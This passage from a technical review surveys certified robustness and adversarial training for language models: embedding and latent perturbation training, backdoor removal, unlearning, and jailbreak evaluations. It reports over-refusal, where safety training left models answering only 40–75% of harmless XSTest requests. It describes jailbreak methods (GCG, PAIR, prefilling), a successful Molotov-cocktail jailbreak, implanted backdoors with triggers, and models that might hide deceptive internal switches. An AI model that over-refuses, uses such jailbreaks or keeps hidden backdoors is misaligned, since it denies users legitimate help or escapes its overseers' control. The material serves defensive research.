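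Nearly all the words in a long review therefore need complete overlap. Ye and colleagues gave every word the same replacements as the other words in its group, if the group was linked by chains of synonyms and had fewer than 100 words. In larger groups, each word got its 100 nearest words as replacements. When they increased this number to 1,000, a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.09% to 67.54%, because the random replacements destroyed too much information.

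A voting system built on BERT, a pretrained language model, certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Without voting, the same model had 91% accuracy on unaltered reviews but 20.1% under attack. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the system estimates the vote from a sample. It applies to the voting system, not to BERT alone, and doesn't cover words outside the synonym lists.

### A certified figure that is not a certificate

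Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound how fast a network's output can change and how fast that rate itself can change. If M_j limits the slope in direction j and T_jk limits the curvature, a change δ to the word vectors moves an output by at most

$$\sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \tfrac12\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

Training adds penalties that lower both limits. A bound like this could certify an input if it shows that no allowed swap can move the outputs far enough to change the label.

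The paper's main result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic, but this is the share of texts on which the network withstood one attack, so a stronger attack might lower it. The paper doesn't report the share of texts for which the bound proves the label.

The 90.7% is also the accuracy on only 1,000 texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Its accuracy on all unaltered texts was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training. Multiplying 90.7% by 63.3% suggests that the network classifies about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The best earlier method had 67.3% under attack and 72.8% on unaltered texts, or about 49% by the same calculation. By this estimate, the improvement is about 8 points rather than 23.4.

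### Insertions and deletions

None of these guarantees covers an added word. The box and hull methods assume a text of fixed length, because each position has its own set of vectors. Boxes fit poorly even when edits only replace characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that if any character can change at any position, the boxes contain every text of the same length.

They instead calculated a number G that limits how much one edit can reduce the lead of the top-scoring class. The label can't change within

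$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{lead}}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. If G is 1, a lead of 2.7 guarantees the label for two edits. Training rescales each layer to keep G at 1 or below. On AG-News, a collection of short news items, one network classified 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. The method certified 38.80% of texts for one character edit and 13.93% for two. Checking every variant within one edit showed that the network was in fact right on 62.07%, so the bound missed more than a third of the robust cases. It takes about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for checking them all.

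Voting works for edits too if the system deletes words at random instead of replacing them. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this method, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended it from two classes to many. Suppose the system deletes each word with probability p and an attacker has replaced r words. With probability pʳ, all the replaced words disappear and the classifier sees only words from the original. The edits can therefore change each vote share by at most 1 − pʳ. A similar argument covers insertions and deletions, and the guaranteed number of edits is

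$$r=\left\lfloor \log_{p}\frac{2-(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the vote shares of the top two answers. If the system deletes 90% of the words, a lead of 90 points guarantees five edits, and even a unanimous vote guarantees only six. Deleting 95% raises the maximum to 13, but then the classifier has to work with a twentieth of the text.

That is enough for some tasks. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on articles averaging 385 words from a dataset for detecting unreliable news. With 95% of the words deleted, accuracy was 92.07%, compared with 94.22% for the ordinary model. The median guarantee covered up to eight word edits, or more than 10⁵⁴ texts. On IMDB reviews, the median was two edits and accuracy fell from 93.47% to 88.26%.

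The certificates hold with 95% confidence, but they don't establish that the label should stay the same. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a text may depend on a single adjective, while the signs of unreliable news are spread across the whole article. A radius of two words may therefore be too large for some reviews, and a radius of eight may be reasonable for a long article.

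### Paraphrases have no membership test

A program can check whether a text is in a substitution set by looking up each word, and whether it is in an edit set by calculating the edit distance. No such procedure exists for checking whether two texts mean the same thing, which depends on the context and on what the reader wants to know. A perfect test would be as hard to find as a perfect measure of distance between images, so researchers use imperfect ones.

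One substitute is a generator. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, search the codes of a generative model for natural-looking texts that a system, such as a machine translator, handles badly. Other researchers produce rewordings with translation models. Generators have the same weaknesses with text as with images. They may change the meaning while keeping the wording natural, for example by turning "now safe" into "not safe", and they leave out every paraphrase that they can't produce.

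An entailment model offers a more direct check. It predicts whether one text follows from another, so two texts should have the same meaning if each follows from the other. But such a model can make mistakes, and an adversary will search for texts that it wrongly accepts. Alzantot and colleagues changed the answers of one entailment model in 70% of attempts. In a sentence about someone heading for a finish line, replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts". This error would exclude a valid paraphrase from the set, while the opposite error would admit a text with a different meaning and train the AI system on a wrong label.

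Sentence encoders, which turn a whole text into a vector, have similar problems. TextFooler used one to reject changes in meaning, but people still gave its texts an average score of 3.28. Morris and colleagues had to raise the required similarity to 0.98, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. A limit this strict works better for swapping a few words than for free rewording.

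People are the best judges, but their answers depend on the question they are asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) took a vote of three people on each text's sentiment, which tests the label but not the full meaning. Human judgement is also too slow for training, because the genetic search can consider 1,200 candidates for a single review. People can instead check a sample afterwards or help set the limits, as they did for Morris and colleagues.

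### What carries over to large language models

When a chat model is trained for output safety, an altered prompt doesn't have to keep its original meaning. Users can type antonyms and broken sentences, so these belong in the uncertainty set, even though they spoil a synonym list for a sentiment classifier. The full set contains every possible prompt, and synonym swaps and small edits of known prompts make up a tiny part of it. Harmful requests that are put in the past tense, translated into another language or reworded persuasively may fall outside that part.

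The certificates cover too few edits for many attacks on chat models. An attacker who appends 20 tokens to a request makes 20 insertions, and RoBERTa's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ such endings. By the formula for random deletion, a guarantee for 20 edits of any kind would require deleting at least 96.6% of the text, even if the vote were unanimous. A chat model could rarely answer a request from what remained. Its replies would also differ in wording, so the system would need a way to decide which ones count as the same answer before taking a vote.

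Abad Rocamora and colleagues identify further obstacles to extending their method. Modern language models first group characters into tokens, so a bound on character edits would have to account for how one edit changes the grouping. Standard transformers, the networks behind these models, also have no finite limit on how fast their outputs can change as their inputs change. Randomised deletion avoids both problems by treating the model as a black box, but Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 shortened copies of the text for each prediction and 4,000 more to estimate the guarantee.

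Substitution and edit sets remain useful where the answer should stay the same. A spam filter should still recognise a message after a few words are swapped, and a chat model should give the same help when a user makes a typing error. A filter that screens prompts for dangerous requests should also give the same result if the edited prompt still asks for the same thing. But deleting "avoid" from a question about how to avoid making a toxic gas changes the request, so a filter that has learned to ignore every one-word edit would get one of the two questions wrong.

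## How does training against perturbed internal states work?

A chat model passes the embeddings of a prompt through dozens of layers, each of which produces new latent states. An adversary can change these vectors instead of the text, so its search takes much less computation.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, draw a ball around the embedding of every token in a harmful request. If E(v_i) is the embedding of token i, the uncertainty set for a request with n tokens is

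$$U(x)=\{(E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n) : \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every}\ i\}$$

The adversary takes ten gradient steps that make a given harmful answer more likely. The training loss resembles that of *MIXAT*, with a fixed refusal as the safe reply. The perturbation radius is between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model.

An earlier method, R2D2, searches for real tokens to append to each request. Finding one ending takes 2,565 forward passes through the model, while the embedding search takes ten forward and ten backward passes. One update of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding perturbations. Over a whole training run, the embedding method used by Xhonneux and colleagues needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

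The resulting robustness carried over to attacks that use real text. The tests used 40 harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that draw out answers the model normally refuses. GCG uses gradients to choose tokens to append, AutoDAN uses a genetic search, and PAIR uses another language model to keep rewriting the request. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model after R2D2 and 10% of the time after embedding training, though it still often succeeded against two of the other models. Fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness, so the gains came from the perturbations and not just from extra training on refusals.

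Training against perturbations within a ball did not make up for narrow training data. The harmful requests in the data were nearly all commands, and the trained models reacted to that style. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite question about how to build a bomb. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to style in their own models.

Why should changes to embeddings protect against changes to tokens at all? Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a simplified transformer that receives N examples of a linear relationship and has to predict the next value. An attacker may change M of the examples by up to ρ each. After training with an embedding radius of ε, the error under attack is at most

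$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σ_i measure how much the embedding step stretches different directions, and O hides constant factors. The first term falls as ε grows, so a larger embedding radius lowers the limit on the error from attacks on the input.

The theorem doesn't help with choosing the radius ε. In its formula, for a given embedding matrix, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows, so a very large radius produces a model that ignores its input. This is the regression counterpart of a chat model that refuses everything. The theorem's inputs are also continuous vectors, so it doesn't address the gap between vectors and real tokens.

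The same trade-off appears in their experiments on real models. Embedding training cut GCG's success rate against Mistral-7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the share of Mistral's answers that a judge preferred to an older model's fell from 91% to 16%. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 71.2% to 20.6%, and the preference rate fell only from 91% to 77%. When Fu and Wang added a penalty that evens out the σ_i, Mistral's preference rate rose to 29% with almost the same robustness, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 46% to 30%.

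### Perturbing a hidden layer

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Let f be the part of the model up to some hidden layer and g the rest, so that the output is g(f(x)). The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

If f is only the embedding step, this is embedding training. Each training round works as it does for pixels, except that the adversary takes gradient steps on δ, the change to the latent state.

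In a transformer, the latent state contains one vector for each token position. Most experiments perturb the residual stream, in which each layer adds its output to these vectors.

One latent state may stand for many inputs that nobody has found. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, considers a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a very hard cryptographic problem. An adversary that searches over inputs would have to solve the problem. But if the model contains an internal switch that turns on when a valid solution appears, an adversary with access to the latent state only has to flip the switch. Training can then teach the model to behave well even with the switch on. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about failures in general, on the grounds that deeper layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does.

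This depends on the model having a switch that the adversary can find. Jermyn acknowledges that a model's calculations could be encrypted, which would make it hard to control the output by changing distant activations. He thinks LAT has to start before a model learns to deceive, because early deception would probably use a simple switch. Readers of the essay objected that training might push the model to hide its switches just beyond the adversary's reach, and Jermyn agreed that it might.

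### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

The objective above is untargeted, meaning the adversary raises the loss on the right answer in any way it can. When the right answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the adversary can succeed by making the model produce nonsense.

A targeted adversary instead looks for the perturbation that makes a given bad answer most likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use triples of a harmful request x, a harmless answer c and a harmful answer r. With h = f(x), the adversary minimises

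$$-\log P(r\mid h+\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid h+\delta)\big)$$

and the model then trains on the same expression with r and c exchanged. A further term, without any perturbation, keeps the model helpful on ordinary requests. It either trains on good answers or penalises departures from the original model's predictions. The adversary perturbs only the positions of the prompt, because it and the model are working towards different answers.

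Strictly speaking, this is no longer a min-max problem, because the perturbation that makes r most likely may not maximize the model's loss. But it concentrates training on the failure developers care about. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B, untargeted LAT damaged general ability less than targeted LAT and was about as robust or slightly less so against most attacks, but it was much weaker against GCG and against attackers who write the beginning of the model's answer.

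Targeted LAT needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, though these don't have to be jailbreaks. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses statements from a personality questionnaire. The adversary pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to disagree.

### Can LAT fix failures nobody has found?

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on three tasks. They implanted eight backdoors in each model by adding poisoned examples to its training data. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data with LAT, with random latent perturbations of the same size, or with adversarial training on the inputs (for text, on the embeddings). The clean data contained no triggers or examples of the attacks used for testing.

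The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It had eight backdoors, four triggered by a small patch and four by an object or feature that occurs in ordinary photographs. The adversary perturbed the activations just before the network's final pooling step. The tests included 18 of the held-out distortions from Kaufmann and colleagues.

The text classifier had to recognise descriptions of people getting injured. Its backdoors were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times. One described a robot as "helpful and harmless" but was labelled "injurious". The adversary perturbed layer 3 of 24. The test attacks were misleading texts written by people.

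Each method was run with several perturbation radii, and the model was saved at several points during training. Ordinary performance was plotted against robustness, and the methods were compared by the area under the curve of best trade-offs. The table shows how much more latent adversarial training (LAT) improved this area than adversarial training did.

| Task | Test | Extra gain from LAT |
|---|---|---|
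| Images | Held-out attacks | 68% |
| Images | Patch backdoors | 68% |
| Images | Natural-feature backdoors | 1.5% |
| Text classification | Human-written attacks | 1.1% |
| Text classification | Backdoors | 1.0% |

On images, every point on the best trade-off curves came from LAT. On text, LAT was ahead only where ordinary performance and robustness were fairly balanced. LAT requires choosing a layer, unlike adversarial training on embeddings. That choice may partly explain the small gains on text, because layer 3 performed best when Casper and colleagues repeated the experiment with different layers.

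The third task was to make the chat model Llama-2-7B forget bad text and backdoors. The model was first fine-tuned on a mixture of good and bad text with eight backdoors, such as the keyword "alpha" followed by a fixed nonsense sentence, and then trained on 10,000 good examples to remove both. With Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected replies, LAT removed backdoors better than embedding training did, but the two methods did equally well at forgetting bad text, probably because the preferred and rejected replies were too similar. With BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful replies, LAT was better at forgetting harmful text, but embedding training was clearly better at removing backdoors. The backdoors were the same in both experiments, so which method works better can depend on the ordinary training data.

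All three kinds of fine-tuning sometimes made a backdoor stronger, depending on the settings and when training stopped. On images, most saved models from most runs of input-space norm-ball training were less robust to the held-out distortions than the model was before training. Some were more robust, so this doesn't contradict the gains that Kaufmann and colleagues found.

Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and they describe LAT as less predictable than adversarial training and harder to set up.

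### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues combined targeted LAT with embedding training and refusal training, which uses no adversary and makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of two Llama models. In the table of results for Llama-3-8B, the first six rows are attack success rates as percentages, and the last is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

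| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient search for tokens | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

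The last column doesn't separate the effect of hidden layers from that of embeddings. The Llama-2-7B experiments do separate them, and embedding training alone reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less. Adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness, but these rates could not fall much further.

The comparison with R2D2 favours LAT more clearly. On Llama-2-7B, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The saving in GPU time was smaller, about 36-fold.

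An automatic grader judged whether each attack had succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it recorded were mistakes, so the true success rates may be lower. Another grader gave higher rates but ranked the methods similarly. People could still find weaknesses in the model by hand. One successful prompt was a request for the history of Molotov cocktails for a school project, followed by a question about how to make one.

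### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

To test LAT against backdoors, the researchers used five models from a competition. Each model normally refused harmful requests but helped with them when the prompt contained a secret keyword. Without using the keyword, the researchers fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer harmless replies, both with and without LAT. They then scored replies to prompts that contained the keyword, with higher scores for safer replies.

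For the keyword "SpyL4bb", the score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with DPO alone and to 2.78 with LAT. For "ILoveAppleJuice", it rose from −4.59 to −4.34 with DPO alone and to 0.00 with LAT. LAT weakened all five backdoors, while DPO alone strengthened one of them. In these runs, LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with DPO.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem. The name comes from an earlier study in which a model behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and adversarial training could make the backdoor stronger. Their experiment was easier in one respect, because although the trigger was unknown, the training data contained harmful replies roughly like those the backdoor produced. The result is good evidence that developers can use targeted LAT without knowing the trigger, but it doesn't show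 that they can use it without a description of the failure.

They also used LAT to make models forget specific knowledge, such as the Harry Potter books. When the prompt contained a summary of the story, a score for how much the model still knew fell from 0.575 to 0.116 after contrastive unlearning, and to 0.039 after the same method with LAT. MMLU accuracy was 1.7 points lower with LAT than without it.

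A second test concerned hazardous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks. The original model answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted text, reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%. But much of the knowledge was still there, since up to 20 training steps on the same two examples brought accuracy back to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Without LAT, such retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model over all the methods and subjects tested, compared with 59.9% with LAT.

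### Does a latent ball contain the real attacks?

Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks and suggest that LAT could therefore support stronger assurances of robustness. A relaxation supports such an assurance only if it is an outer one. For a ball around f(x), this means that every real input x′ in the original set U(x) must produce a latent state within the radius:

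$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \max_{x'\in U(x)} \|f(x')-f(x)\|$$

LAT does not ensure that the allowed perturbations cover the latent states of every input in U(x), because the developer picks the radius. If U(x) contains every prompt, the radius would have to be large enough to reach from one request's latent state to those of all the others.

Suppose a hidden unit has the value 0 for ordinary prompts and 10 when a backdoor's trigger is present, and the model misbehaves whenever the value exceeds 5. A ball of radius 2 around an ordinary state contains no failure, so the model can have a perfect worst-case loss over that ball and keep its backdoor. With a radius of 6, the adversary can reach 5.5 and expose the failure. But the larger ball also allows changes of up to 6 in every other direction, and some of these may turn a harmless request into something the model ought to treat differently. LAT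 can therefore find a real failure even when the triggered state lies outside the ball, but a low loss over the ball does not guarantee that the model behaves well on real inputs.

A latent ball also contains states that no prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studied steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It proved that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as a steered model. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so their latent states are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shift will almost never land exactly on one. However, a model could behave the same way at two nearby states, and the proof does not establish how close a prompt can come to a steered state.

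Their experiments give some evidence on how closely prompts can reproduce steered activations. Steering made three small models answer harmful requests. When the researchers searched for the tokens whose activations best matched the steered ones, they mostly recovered the original request, which the unsteered model refuses. Putting 32 to 64 examples of compliance before the request often got the model to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Steering and prompting therefore seem to produce the same bad behaviour through different latent states. The tests covered only ten prompts for each kind of steering, and steering vectors aren't the perturbations that a LAT adversary finds.

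In standard transformers, the unreachable states result from having to use real tokens. Casper and colleagues instead attribute them to layers that can't produce every possible output, but Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that standard transformer blocks can produce any latent state if the embeddings can be chosen freely. Such a block outputs x + F(x), where F is continuous, and is bounded because the block first rescales its input. For any desired output y, the function y − F(x) maps a large enough ball into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some x satisfies x = y − F(x), and this x produces y. A hidden perturbation therefore always corresponds to some change in the embeddings, though perhaps a very large one.

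Training a model to withstand small latent perturbations can help against a real attack without protecting against larger latent changes. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with and without latent adversarial training (LAT). Forcing the answer to begin with "Here" succeeded 92.8% of the time against the ordinary model and never against the LAT model. Steering the activations succeeded 99% of the time against the ordinary model and 91% against the LAT model. This fits the stated aim of Casper and colleagues, who want robustness to unforeseen inputs, not to attackers who can edit activations.

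### How much freedom should the adversary have?

Jermyn calls the adversary a surgeon and argues that a surgeon with enough freedom can always make the model fail. If the model must never output the word "kill", a surgeon who can change the last layer can always push its activations towards that word, however well the model reasons. More generally, if any latent state leads to a bad output, a large enough ball around any other state contains that bad state. The worst-case loss is then high for every model that can still produce the word, even if it never would in use.

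Jermyn therefore suggests keeping the surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. These limits could loosen as the model becomes more robust. A reader pointed out that a limit on each activation can protect the switch that LAT is supposed to find. If the switch needs a large change, the surgeon has to make many small changes earlier in the network, and finding the right ones may be as hard as solving the cryptographic problem. The reader proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Jermyn agreed and suggested penalizing the surgeon's edits according to their size, much as Sinha and colleagues penalize moving training examples.

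In their experiments, Casper and colleagues use simpler limits. They restrict the perturbation to a radius and clip the perturbed activations to the lowest and highest values in the current batch. Clipping prevents extreme values but still allows combinations of values that no input produces. It could also exclude a backdoor's activation if it is unusually large, because a clean batch contains no trigger.

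A plain radius allows the same size of change in every direction, although some activations vary much more than others. Casper and colleagues scaled the allowed change in each activation by how much it varies and found no clear difference. In the Harry Potter test, Sheshadri and colleagues combined a similar correction with a restriction on which parameters could change, and the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.

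Perturbing several layers gives the adversary more freedom than perturbing one. A change at layer 8, for example, alters the states at layers 16, 24 and 30, where the adversary can then add further changes. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius, than from perturbing one. Their choice of layer 30 out of 32 goes against Jermyn's advice to avoid the end of the network.

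Casper and colleagues say that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that they have no principled way to choose it. A person can see how much an image changes when its pixels shift by up to 8 brightness levels, but can't check what a distance of 2 in a hidden layer means. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a suitable radius in every experiment. For one unlearning method, they had to use a smaller radius at an earlier layer because a larger one let the adversary stop the model from forgetting anything.

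Later studies still each choose their own radius. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a radius of 6.0 at the embeddings and three hidden layers, with 16 search steps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 at four hidden layers, with 8 steps, and keeps that radius for three different models. These numbers don't show which adversary is stronger, because the scale of the activations differs between models and layers. Developers have to test the trained model on real inputs to find out whether a radius was suitable.

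## Do perturbed internal states stand in for the attacks language models meet?

An attacker can try several methods on the same request and needs only one of them to work. *MIXAT* therefore measures the at-least-one attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack on a list succeeds. If b_ia is 1 when attack a succeeds on request i and 0 otherwise, the rate over n requests is

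$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a b_{ia}$$

The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds is the counterpart of union accuracy for images. It is usually higher than the success rate of the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different requests. For example, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of 40 harmful requests against the Zephyr-7B model that Xhonneux and colleagues had trained with embedding perturbations, but at least one attack succeeded on 70%. A gradient search for extra tokens succeeded on only 5%. Most of the successful attacks reworded the request, and a small ball around the original request's embeddings does not contain such rewordings.

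### Adding a ball to a set of rewordings

Let R(x) be a set of rewordings of the prompt x, and let B be a ball of perturbations with radius ε. *MIXAT* compares two ways of combining them:

$$U_{\text{union}}(x) = R(x)\,\cup\,\{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

$$U_{\text{sum}}(x) = \{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here x + δ means the embeddings of x plus the perturbation δ. The union contains the unperturbed rewordings and a ball around the original prompt, while the sum contains a ball around every rewording.

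Suppose a prompt is a single number. The original is 0, its only rewording is 5, and the radius is 1. The union contains the interval from −1 to 1 and the point 5, while the sum contains the interval from 4 to 6. If the model fails at 5.5, only training on the sum can expose the failure. The sum also contains the union if the original prompt counts as one of its own rewordings. The training procedure in effect counts it this way, because it perturbs the original prompt in half of the batches and a reworded prompt in the other half. A language model writes the rewordings using one of 40 persuasion strategies, chosen at random.

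The table shows results for Zephyr-7B as percentages. The middle columns are attack success rates, and the last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | Persuasive rewording | Repeated rewriting | Gradient search for tokens | At least one of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worst-case training | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
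| Rewordings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Embedding ball only | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Union | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Sum, with some gradient-search prompts | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

The model remained vulnerable to the gradient search when trained only on rewordings, and to rewording when trained only on the ball, so neither set can replace the other. Both ways of combining them removed most of the remaining failures.

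The evidence that the sum is more robust than the union is weaker. The union's 22.5% is nine of 40 requests, and the sum's 15% is six, though the paper's text gives 12.5% for the sum, which is five. The sum also did better on Llama-3-8B, where at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests with the sum and 37.5% with the union. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 7.5% with the sum, compared with 82.5% with embedding training.

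The adversary also has to be updated as the model changes. When the researchers prepared all the attacked examples in advance using the original model, the at-least-one rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama. Adding prompts from a gradient search to a tenth of the training examples made training take about eight times as long.

### The cost in harmless requests

The 250 harmless requests come from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Before worst-case training, Zephyr refused about 1% of them. It refused 26% after training on the sum and 53% after training on the union, so the sum, which is the larger set, led to fewer of these refusals. This is consistent with the rule that enlarging a set can't lower the best worst-case loss, because that loss covers only the harmful requests.

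The drop in harmless requests answered was larger for other models. After training on the sum, Llama-3-8B answered 40.0% of them, down from 98.0%, and Qwen2.5-32B answered 47.2%, down from 98.8%. This drop hardly shows up in tests of general ability: Zephyr's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 56.2% to 55.8%. Even a set of 40 simple harmless questions, phrased like the harmful ones, missed most of the problem, since the Zephyr model trained on the sum answered 97.5% of them.

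Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. The method stores what the model has learned in a small set of added weights, and multiplying these by a number below 1 lets more attacks succeed but preserves more of the model's usefulness. *MIXAT* reports good robustness with little loss of general performance for multipliers between 0.5 and 1, but above 1 the model refuses far too much.

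### Prompts that training never sampled

Both sets are built around a fixed list of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues argue that such a list leaves an error that no search around its members can remove. Write R for the expected worst-case loss over all the prompts that might lead to harmful answers, R̂ for the average worst-case loss over the training prompts, and S for the average loss that the adversary actually finds. Then

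$$R - S = (R-\hat R) + (\hat R - S)$$

The first bracket is the error from prompts that the training data don't represent, such as requests in the past tense. The second is the error from an adversary that fails to find the worst point around a training prompt. A stronger adversary reduces only the second error.

To reduce the first, they generate more prompts with a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they can continue a prompt with an answer but can't easily work backwards. A diffusion language model can fill in a missing part anywhere in a text. Given a harmful answer, it can supply prompts that would plausibly lead to it. The method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), works as follows:

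1. Take a harmful answer from an existing collection and generate 1,000 possible prompts for it.
2. Try each prompt on the model that is to be trained, and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful replies.
3. Search for a perturbation of each remaining prompt's embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely.
4. Train the model to refuse under that perturbation, while keeping its predictions on ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

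The infinite radius in step 3 leaves one fewer setting to tune. The set around a 20-token prompt then contains the embeddings of every other 20-token prompt, but the limit on search steps keeps the adversary in a small part of this set. Relating that limit to the prompts attackers write is no easier than relating a radius to them.

### What the bound on the generator's error covers

Generated prompts help only if they resemble the ones people would write. For a harmful answer y, let q(x|y) be the true distribution of prompts that lead to it and p(x|y) the generator's distribution. Their total variation distance is half the sum of |q(x|y) − p(x|y)| over all prompts. Suppose that this distance is at most ε on average over the harmful answers, and that the worst-case loss around any prompt is between −M and M. (This ε measures the generator's error and is not a radius.) For each answer, the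 expected losses under the two distributions can then differ by at most

$$\sum_x |q(x|y)-p(x|y)|\,M = 2M\cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

Averaging over the answers gives the theorem of Hu and colleagues, where R_diff is the expected worst-case loss on prompts from the generator:

$$|R - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

The theorem bounds only an average over prompts, so it doesn't rule out terrible behaviour on rare ones. Suppose M is 10 and the generator is perfect except that it never produces one in every thousand prompts. Then ε is 0.001 and the two average losses differ by at most 0.02. But the model could have a loss of 10 on all the missing prompts, and an attacker would look for those.

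Nobody can check the condition either, because measuring ε requires knowing the true distribution q. The bound also applies to everything the generator produces, whereas training uses only the most harmful 16 of every 1,000 prompts, a selection that makes sense for finding failures but no longer follows p. The training loss contains logarithms of probabilities, which are unbounded unless the probabilities stay away from zero. The theorem therefore gives a reason to want a better generator, but no usable figure for the remaining risk.

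### Most of the gain is on one attack

Hu and colleagues tested their method on 100 kinds of harmful request. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. In the "diffusion prompts" attack, a diffusion model writes the prompts the same way as in training.

| Training | Gradient search | Repeated rewriting | Random changes | Diffusion prompts | At least one of five attacks | XSTest score |
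|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worst-case training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding perturbations | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Sum, with gradient-search prompts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

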